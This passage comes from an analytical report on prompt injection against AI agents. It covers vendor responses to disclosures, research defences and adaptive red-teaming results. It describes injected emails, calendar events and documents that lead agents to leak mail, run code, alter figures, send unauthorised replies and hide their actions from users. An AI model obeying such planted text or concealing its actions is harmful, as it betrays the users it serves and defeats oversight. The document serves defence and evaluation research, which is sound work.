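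Google's word "only" also becomes inaccurate once the assistant can answer invitations or send mail, because a person no longer has to take the last step. BGR notes that researchers had already used calendar invitations to hijack an AI and take control of a smart home. A vendor that dismisses a report as social engineering may therefore need to reconsider that decision whenever the product gains a permission.

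### A limit of every model

Vendors can also argue that a report describes a well-known weakness. An ordinary bug comes from faulty code that a programmer can correct. If language models are "inherently confusable", as David C argues, there is no such code to correct, and a new wording of an old attack is another example of the same weakness.

This creates a problem for the people who handle reports. Google excluded jailbreaks from its rewards partly because it was hard to tell when two were duplicates, and because there might be infinitely many, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) makes the related point that if an AI feature's specification says only that it should respond helpfully, an unhelpful response doesn't clearly violate the specification, and an engineer may not be able to reproduce it.

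But products differ in ways that a limit common to all models can't explain. FireTail found the invisible-character problem in Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not in ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Russell made the same objection to Microsoft, saying that Claude refused inputs that Copilot accepted. The more resistant products still aren't immune, and Claude's desktop app ran code from a calendar event. The general limit explains why researchers keep finding new attacks, but it doesn't show that a vendor was unable to block a particular one.

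Vendors also control the software around the model. They decide which outside addresses it can contact, what it displays and which tools can run without approval. A weakness in the model is therefore a poor reason to leave a route for data theft open in that software.

### What the user approved

Anthropic's spokesperson said LayerX's attack could reach only someone who had "intentionally installed these tools" and allowed them to run without asking first. The company advised users to treat such tools as cautiously as any other third-party software. Microsoft relied on approval at an earlier step when the security company Tenable reported that instructions in a file name could affect GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft believed the Workspace Trust feature should prevent the problem. That feature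 lets programmers tell the code editor whether to trust a project folder.

The argument is that software can't protect people from every choice they make. A vendor has given users control if it asks for permission, respects their answer and lets them change it. If it then blocked tools they had deliberately installed, many would complain that the product didn't work.

This case depends on exactly what the user approved. Someone who connects a calendar and installs a tool for running code has approved both, but hasn't agreed to let anyone who sends an invitation use the calendar to command the tool. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the permission is genuine but the request comes from the wrong person. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, objected to this automatic link between a low-risk source and a high-risk tool. Trusting a project folder raises a similar problem,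 because a programmer may want to run the project without having an assistant follow instructions hidden in its file names.

Anthropic's own later research also makes approval a weak defence. In August, the company argued for replacing routine approvals with auto mode because its testers rarely refused dangerous commands. Installing a tool is a bigger decision than answering one of fifty prompts, so the two positions don't directly contradict each other. But someone who gave permission once, months ago, probably wasn't thinking of a hostile calendar event.

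### The customer's configuration

The argument from permissions goes further than the one from approval because it makes the customer responsible for the whole setup. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* reports that Anthropic told the news site "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the existing security controls on the user's system.

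The vendors' best argument is probably that the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions, and often only the customer knows which ones a job requires. A model developer can't see that a particular inbox contains medical records, or that a test database is really the live one.

But customers choose from options that the vendor has designed. LayerX pointed out that Chrome's browser extensions run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while Claude Desktop Extensions ran without one and with full privileges on the computer. Customers could decline to install the extensions, but Anthropic chose to run them outside a sandbox, distributed them through its own marketplace and made them installable with one click. Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who has to secure each part.

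The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published such a division four months later. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June 2026) divides the work as follows.

| Party | Role in securing the agent |
|---|---|
| Developers of the underlying model | Anticipate likely uses, assess general risks, help others add safeguards, and keep working on defences against prompt injection |
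| Deployers, who offer the agent to users | Isolate the agent, give it only the access it needs, monitor it, check inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs where appropriate |
| Providers of tools and harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop) | Supply components that developers and deployers can build into their agents |
| Third parties, such as shops and websites | Possibly detect what an agent has authority to do |
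| Users | Decide what to use the agent for, and grant or withdraw permissions |

The brief supports part of the vendors' argument, because it says potential damage grows directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. But it also lists prompt injection among the developers' unfinished work, and says guidance should match the parts each party directly controls. One company can occupy several rows of the table. In the LayerX case, Anthropic developed the model, built the desktop app and ran the marketplace, so the user's choice of extensions covered only part of the system.

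The table describes tool providers but assigns them almost no duties. Elsewhere, the brief calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it, and it describes directories of vetted tools as one response to compromised suppliers. It also warns that some forms of human approval may create "the illusion of oversight". The brief assigns tasks but doesn't settle who should pay when several parties each did part of their job, so a buyer would need to specify that in a contract.

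### Two reports that vendors accepted

Superhuman, which makes an email program with an AI assistant, could have used most of these arguments. Its users had connected their own mailboxes, and the assistant's confusion was a known weakness of language models. But when PromptArmor, a company that monitors other firms' AI products, sent it a report, Superhuman treated the report as an urgent incident.

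PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a user who asks Superhuman's assistant for a summary of recent mail. The assistant follows instructions in an unopened message and sends the contents of other emails to an attacker, through a connection to an outside site that the company allowed. In testing, the leak included financial, legal and medical material, and a single response exposed parts of more than 40 emails.

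PromptArmor reported the problem on the night of Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman acknowledged it the same day. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. It released more patches on 18 December and, after PromptArmor reported further problems, on 11 January. The two companies disclosed the case together on 12 January. Willison credited Superhuman with treating the leak as a high-priority incident. He traced the leak to a rule that let the program load images from an approved site, so Superhuman could stop the theft by changing its own software.

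Copilot for Word was much harder to repair. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that if a Word document contained hidden instructions, they could make Copilot alter a new document based on it and copy the instructions into the new one. In his demonstration, Copilot halved the figures in a financial report. The altered report could then affect the next document drafted from it, even after the original file was gone.

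According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new version of Copilot's editing feature stopped the original attack in early April, but a reworded one succeeded, and Microsoft opened a second case. On 14 July, Microsoft changed the model to GPT-5.5, but Måløy got past that fix by the following day. Microsoft had no complete fix when Måløy published the research on 28 July, 144 days after reporting it instead of the usual 90.

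Måløy praised Microsoft's cooperation, so the long delay wasn't a disguised refusal. Superhuman had an outside connection it could close, but Copilot for Word has to read source documents and write new ones, and the attack used both abilities. Microsoft's difficulty supports the claim that some prompt injections have no ordinary patch. Accepting the report still helped customers, because it led to partial fixes and gave Måløy time to coordinate a warning. Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted and to check Copilot's changes before sending anything on.

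Even a completed fix can depend on the customer's settings. Måløy also found that hidden instructions in external email could manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for instance into changing meeting times in a daily summary. Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has turned on a setting that marks outside senders.

### Bounties, CVE numbers and sales

Whether a report counts as a vulnerability also depends on the rules that vendors write, for their own purposes, for bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Microsoft pays $250 to $30,000 for Copilot reports, but only if the flaw was new to the company and is rated Critical or Important. A researcher who can make Copilot write false figures, but can't steal data or perform a privileged action, may therefore get no payment.

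Google's AI programme, announced in October 2025, also pays according to the result of the attack. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. These terms encourage researchers to look for serious consequences, and Google avoids paying for every strange answer. But under these terms, a report's rejection is weak evidence of whether the model followed an attacker's instructions.

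Another common rule excludes flaws the company already knows about, and Google (2023) included it in its criteria for AI reports. In July 2026, Willison described a case in which a web page could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid the researcher, Ayush Paul, no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally, and has since fixed it. An unpaid report can therefore describe a real flaw that the vendor goes on to fix.

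The label can also determine what kind of repair a company must make. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from "abuse risks", which are often part of how a feature works and call for protections against misuse. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. Tenable first contacted GitHub with its report on 9 July 2025, but it couldn't use the reporting portal that GitHub required and got a case opened only on 6 August, through Microsoft.

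A flaw that a vendor accepts may receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Microsoft can assign these numbers itself, and did so for a chain of Copilot flaws that it later patched, as Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* records. A flaw can receive a number even when customers don't need to install a fix. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* lists three such flaws from May 2026 that Microsoft had already fixed on its own servers.

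BeyondMachines reported that the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions had no CVE number, although LayerX gave it a severity score of 10. Comparing vendors by counting CVEs may therefore penalise companies that admit their flaws. The severity score also needs caution, because LayerX sells security products. FireTail and PromptArmor also stand to gain when a finding attracts attention.

Vendors' commercial interests are larger. A vendor that accepts a report may have to do engineering work, publish notices and remove a feature that customers like. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent may make it less useful, and The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* notes that the Word disclosure came while Microsoft was promoting Copilot, with 30 million paid seats. None of this proves that sales decided how any vendor answered a report, but vendors judge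 reports about their own products and have a commercial reason to reject them.

Publicity may change that calculation. PromptArmor (2026) publicly disclosed a data leak in Notion's AI assistant on 7 January, and Notion deployed a fix that night. OpenAI also fixed a leak of connected email through its Codex agent after PromptArmor reported it privately in April 2026.

When a vendor declines a report, a buyer mainly learns who will bear the risk. Anthropic's answer to LayerX left it with users of the extensions. Those who had installed no tool that could run code were safe from that attack, while those who had one running without approval prompts could lose control of the whole computer. Anthropic's answer was the same for both groups, so a buyer has to work out the size of the risk from the agent's permissions and the untrusted content it reads.

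## The case that no model can be made immune

Vendors' critics argue that training and safeguards can make prompt injection rarer, but that nobody can build a language model that is immune to it. A vendor relies on the same claim when it closes a report because every language model has this weakness. OpenAI, which sells agents to the public, largely agrees. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which it published on 22 December 2025, compares the problem to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

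The post describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. In one example, the model placed a message in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the message and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and expects to keep lowering the risk by repeating the process. But it says the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

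Two weeks earlier, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had written that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, called it an unsolved architectural problem. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Fogel's reason is that nothing reliably enforces different privileges within the single sequence a model reads. Fogel works for a security company, Pillar Security, so has an interest in the problem lasting. OpenAI has the opposite interest, so its admission carries more weight.

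Simon Willison objected to Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 on similar grounds, writing that protections that rely on AI are "non-deterministic by nature". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can go wrong when an attacker changes the input. The critics want the kind of rule that databases have, whose result someone can predict for every possible input.

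### What a database has that a model lacks

SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by author, and builds each command by pasting the visitor's text between quotation marks. A search for Woolf produces this:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'`

A search for O'Brien produces this:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

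The apostrophe in the name closes the quotation early. The database treats "O" as the author's name, tries to parse "Brien" as part of the command, and returns an error. The visitor did nothing wrong, but in SQL injection an attacker exploits the same mistake by entering text that the database can execute.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The website sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database determines the command's structure without the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. This protection doesn't depend on anyone having seen a particular attack before.

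It works because the database only compares the name with its entries and doesn't need to understand it. A language model has no equivalent step. Developers can label an email however they like, but the model must still process it to summarise it. Agents should also sometimes act on what they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of learning to use a programming interface from its documentation and following links on a web page.

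David C calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous", but fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. Even though a fix was available, SQL injection attacks only peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and websites took years of breaches to adopt better defaults.

### Which role a model assigns to text

The labels do have some effect on a model, and Ye and colleagues measured how much. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in turn in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the marker from the numbers the model computed internally for each token. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only from differences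 that the markers caused.

The probes were then applied to real conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the probe rated the model's written reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. With all the markers removed, the figure was 83%. With the entire conversation marked as user text, it was 85% again, so the style of the text had more effect than its label.

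The result held for other roles and models. Across 200 conversations, users' messages were relabelled as tool output, the label a stranger's email carries when it reaches a mail assistant. The messages still registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88% in the four models probed: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

To test whether this confusion affects behaviour, the researchers attacked six OpenAI models: the two gpt-oss models, o4-mini, and GPT-5 in its nano, mini and full sizes. They combined 313 harmful chat requests with passages that imitated the model's own reasoning. About 60% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0% to 4% for the requests alone. When another model reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The paper presents this drop as a result for all six models, but an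 appendix gives the same two figures for gpt-oss-20b alone.

Those requests came from the user, so they tested something closer to jailbreaking than to hijacking an agent. A separate experiment tested an agent that could run commands on a computer holding a file of secrets. Its task was to summarise a web page containing an injection. Ordinary injections led it to upload the file in 0% to 2% of attempts on most of the models, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In a further 1,000 attempts with ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2% for the injections that registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most.

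Ye and colleagues conclude that these models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones, and that defending them this way is endless "whack-a-mole". The agent results support the claim about recognition. The claim that the game is endless is a forecast, and none of the models tested is current. The probes covered models of at most about 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether different training could produce clean boundaries between roles.

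### Attempts to build the separation into models

Researchers have tried to create such boundaries since at least 2024, when Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to obey the ranking of roles, which they called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system prompt and the user.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule exactly. The rule starts with every possible response and goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest. At each role, it keeps only the responses that the role's instructions allow, unless that would leave none, in which case it ignores those instructions. Read literally, the rule only settles conflicts. Someone who asks for a summary of their inbox hasn't forbidden the assistant to forward mail, so a stranger's request to forward it could count as compatible. The operator has to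 rule that out in the system prompt, or the model has to learn in training that tool output carries no authority.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while another model kept generating harder ones. They then paid 127 people, who revised their attempts as they went, to attack it on simple tasks such as getting it to reveal a PIN or use a banned word. Training cut the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded from 36.2% to 11.7%, and adding a second model to check the output cut it to 7.1%. Per attempt, the success rates were 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%. On OpenAI's fixed test of injections against agents, the trained model resisted 100% of attacks, up from 44%. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

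Other researchers have concentrated on marking the data. A 2024 method called StruQ, short for structured queries, puts instructions and data in blocks marked by reserved tokens. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers, one following the user and one following an injection, so that it learns to prefer the first. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

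A more radical approach changes how the model represents the data internally. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and normally the word "send" gets the same list whoever wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) takes the numbers in each data token's embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, so nothing written in an email can change its label. After ordinary training without examples of attacks, average attack success across the models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one fixed test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

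The best recent result is in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), which modifies attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention runs through many parallel units, called heads, and the method gives each head learned settings that can reduce the weight of untrusted text. An email can then have little influence on a head that helps carry out instructions, while other heads still process it. The table shows the share of attackers' goals achieved on a test called InjecAgent. The trained attackers were language models that had practised rewriting attacks against a particular target, and the figures are for the most successful one.

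| Protection | GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | GPT-OSS-20B, trained attacker | Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | Llama-3.3-70B, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 16% | 99% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 85% | 5% | 82% |
| Heads of Security | 0% | 10% | 0% | 1% |

This is a large improvement, and the method barely reduced the models' scores on general tests. Agents built on ASIDE did much worse, often failing to produce usable tool calls and completing only 10% of the ordinary tasks on one benchmark. But the new method doesn't make a model immune. Attackers with full access to the model's internals still reached a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computing power as they needed against the unprotected model. The settings can reduce attention to untrusted text almost to zero, but can't eliminate it.

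### What the impossibility arguments prove

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of such work can give a guarantee while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation. They ask whether a model's important decisions, such as whether to call a tool, can depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its wording or encoding. Their argument has three steps.

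1. A word has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so nothing inside the model can recover the source without error. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − d). Here d measures how far apart the model's representations of the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.
2. Untrusted text enters the computation that produces tool calls, because otherwise the model couldn't use it.
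3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can reword a message without limit. Correct behaviour on the wordings in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new one.

So nobody can certify such a model by training and testing it on examples. The paper makes the stronger claim that perfect behaviour is impossible, but the third step doesn't establish this, because a model might handle every untested wording correctly without anyone being able to know in advance. The proof also gives no failure rate. In the paper's tests of five known types of attack on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused all five.

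The proof doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation, including ones in which a program outside the model authorises tool calls. The paper describes ASIDE as an early example of the separation it recommends. Attacks still succeeded against ASIDE, so a design isn't safe just because the proof doesn't apply to it.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make an argument that would apply even if separation worked perfectly. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the claim is true, the assistant should process the refund, and if it is false, the email is an attack. An assistant that can't check the claim sees the same email in both cases, so it processes the refund with the same probability, p, in both. It falls for the false claim with probability p and wrongly refuses the true one with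 probability 1 − p, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

This holds only if the assistant has no way to check, such as looking up the approval or asking the user. The authors say their proof doesn't show that an uncheckable case will always exist, but they expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

Their experiments suggest that current models are poor at this kind of judgement. They gave an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that did not authorise it to send anything. An attacking model then wrote emails containing false claims of permission and revised them, with up to 15 tries in each of three runs. The assistant sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails.

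Training a model to separate instructions from data made it more likely to act beyond the user's request. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of emails that claimed some authority for their requests. The version with SecAlign training did so for 88.2%. A buyer can't assume that a model trained to ignore injected commands will also respect the limits of the user's request.

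*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the boldest prediction. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, because attackers have repeatedly beaten such defences, first in image-recognition systems and then in language models. That record justifies caution, but a single lasting defence would count against the conjecture. The paper also accepts that protections in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks.

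### Rare failures and identical copies

The impossibility arguments rule out a guarantee, not a low failure rate, so they are compatible with the very low rates that Anthropic reports for its recent models. A company could sensibly give a model that fails once in a million attempts work that it would never give one that fails every other time. After the public email challenge, Willison wrote that the laboratories' training does appear to make attacks much harder. But the 6,000 failed attacks gave "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and Willison still advised against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

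Employees also get tricked into paying false invoices and opening malicious attachments, and companies still let them handle money and mail. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". That standard is much easier to meet than immunity, because the agent only needs to fall for fewer tricks than the person who would otherwise do the job.

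But a company's employees are all different, and a fraud that works on one may make the next suspicious. Copies of a model are identical, so a message that works on one has a good chance of working on others with similar instructions and permissions. It may even work on different models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to assistants built on three other models. The emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who finds one effective text can send it to thousands of organisations at once.

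Identical copies of an agent are also faster to fix. OpenAI retrained its Atlas agent once and delivered the new version to every user, which no employer could do with its staff. But retraining doesn't protect users who receive the malicious message before somebody notices the attack.

David C advises organisations to plan for the risk that remains. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. David C also tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

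## Whether test results hold against attackers who adapt

An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the product. Many published rates come from fixed tests, in which the tester runs prewritten attacks without adapting them to the system. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed, revise it and try again, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Defences that kept the attack success rate close to zero on fixed tests have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks.

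The US government published an early demonstration, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested agents built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. It used AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of attempts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of attempts.

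The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, although their writers had practised only on office tasks. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without knowing the target environment in detail. The model tested is long out of date, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because only the attacks changed.

### Why a low score on a fixed test can mislead

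A fixed test takes little effort to run and anyone can repeat it, so it is useful for checking that a new version of a product hasn't got worse. But developers know the attacks too. A filter trained on known injections may learn features they share, such as typical phrases, without learning to recognise attempts to redirect the agent. Such a filter can block the whole test set, yet an attacker needs only one wording without those features to get past it.

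A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Any filter in front of that model, even one that did nothing, would have scored close to zero.

Even a developer's claim to have tested adaptively isn't enough to show that a defence works. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 a team working on image recognition broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. The people who build a defence may not attack it as hard or as cleverly as an outsider would.

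One of the leading laboratories warns in a recent system card that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security" (quoted in Damianakis and Psounis, *AutoPI*, 2026).

### Twelve defences under attack

The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten protect against prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly protect against jailbreaks.

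The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated: one relied on calculations inside the target model, one was a language model trained by trial and error, and one searched through many variants for promising ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best.

The table gives the share of test cases in which an automated attacker eventually succeeded, so the rates are per scenario.

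| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording tuned on known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
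| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a hidden task | Bypassed in every case |

These defenses had done much better against AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%.

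On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. A vendor that tests only with automated attackers may therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

Repeated attempts explain part of the jump from 2% to 96%. AgentDojo's fixed test normally makes one attempt per scenario, whereas the adaptive attackers could make many. The attackers also had help that outsiders rarely get, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend this by saying they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. They also caution against ranking the defences by these rates, because they tested each one differently.

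They still see some use for filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the attacks also got past several filters used together. Surviving such a test wouldn't prove a defence safe, since the most an evaluation can do, in their words, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Newer defences and weaker attackers

Ma and colleagues then tested ten defences, old and new, against an attacker with far fewer advantages. It had no information about which defence it faced or what the user had asked for. Its only feedback was how often its text had worked, and it had six rounds to improve each attack.

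Even this modest attacker undid much of the apparent protection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% on the fixed test to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a newer filter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. With the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. Even the 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini is well below the 71% against PIGuard in 2025. The two studies used different models and procedures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that an attacker with less information does less damage.

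Attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the user let the content the agent read determine the action, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. People tend to make open-ended requests like this of an assistant that handles their mail, so a test made up of precise requests will understate their risk.

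The strong filters PIGuard and Protect AI also cut the share of normal tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. A vendor can lower the attack success rate by blocking more, so that rate means little unless the vendor also reports how much useful work the agent still did. The defences that held up best in this test restricted what the agent could do with untrusted content.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks on PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign had low success rates in a fixed test, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The fixed test covered 420 cases, while the adaptive test covered only 40, which the researchers describe as a "vulnerable subset". This choice of cases probably makes the gap look larger than it would be across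 all 420.

An adaptive test can also err in the vendor's favour if the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injection, reports tests with an automated attacker that was supposed to learn from its results. Against most of the models and defences tested, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper limits its claims to fixed attacks instead of presenting this as a perfect result, and states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

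A low attack success rate is more convincing when the same attacker succeeds against other targets. Shilov and colleagues' results for Heads of Security meet this standard, because the trained attackers that mostly failed against the protected models almost always beat the unprotected ones.

### The Gray Swan competition

Most of these studies tested defences that researchers or security companies had added to a model. The largest public record of attacks on the laboratories' own models comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, the security company that also makes Shade. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

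An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid from the user that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A marketing email containing injected instructions leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

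Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did what the attacker wanted in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the rest of the rules in about half of those. More resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. For a company whose agent can pay invoices, the rates of harmful action matter more than the published rates, because the money is sent whether or not the agent reports it. Concealment matters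 most where someone checks the agent's reports and could reverse a mistake in time.

Other conditions favoured the participants. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had asked vendors to switch off any filters, and most of the models ran without written reasoning. The results therefore describe models on their own, and a finished product with its safeguards on should do better.

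A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training mattered more, so buyers can't infer a model's security from its general benchmark scores.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

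After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

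One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit a weakness in how all these models follow instructions.

An attacker who wants to reach many products has a reason to practise on the most resistant model available. Practising on a weak one is much less useful. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on two small open models failed to carry over to GPT-5. An automated attacker that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded in about 5% of attempts. Needing access to a strong model is a real obstacle for attackers, but they can get that access by buying a subscription.

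### Newer models and stronger attackers

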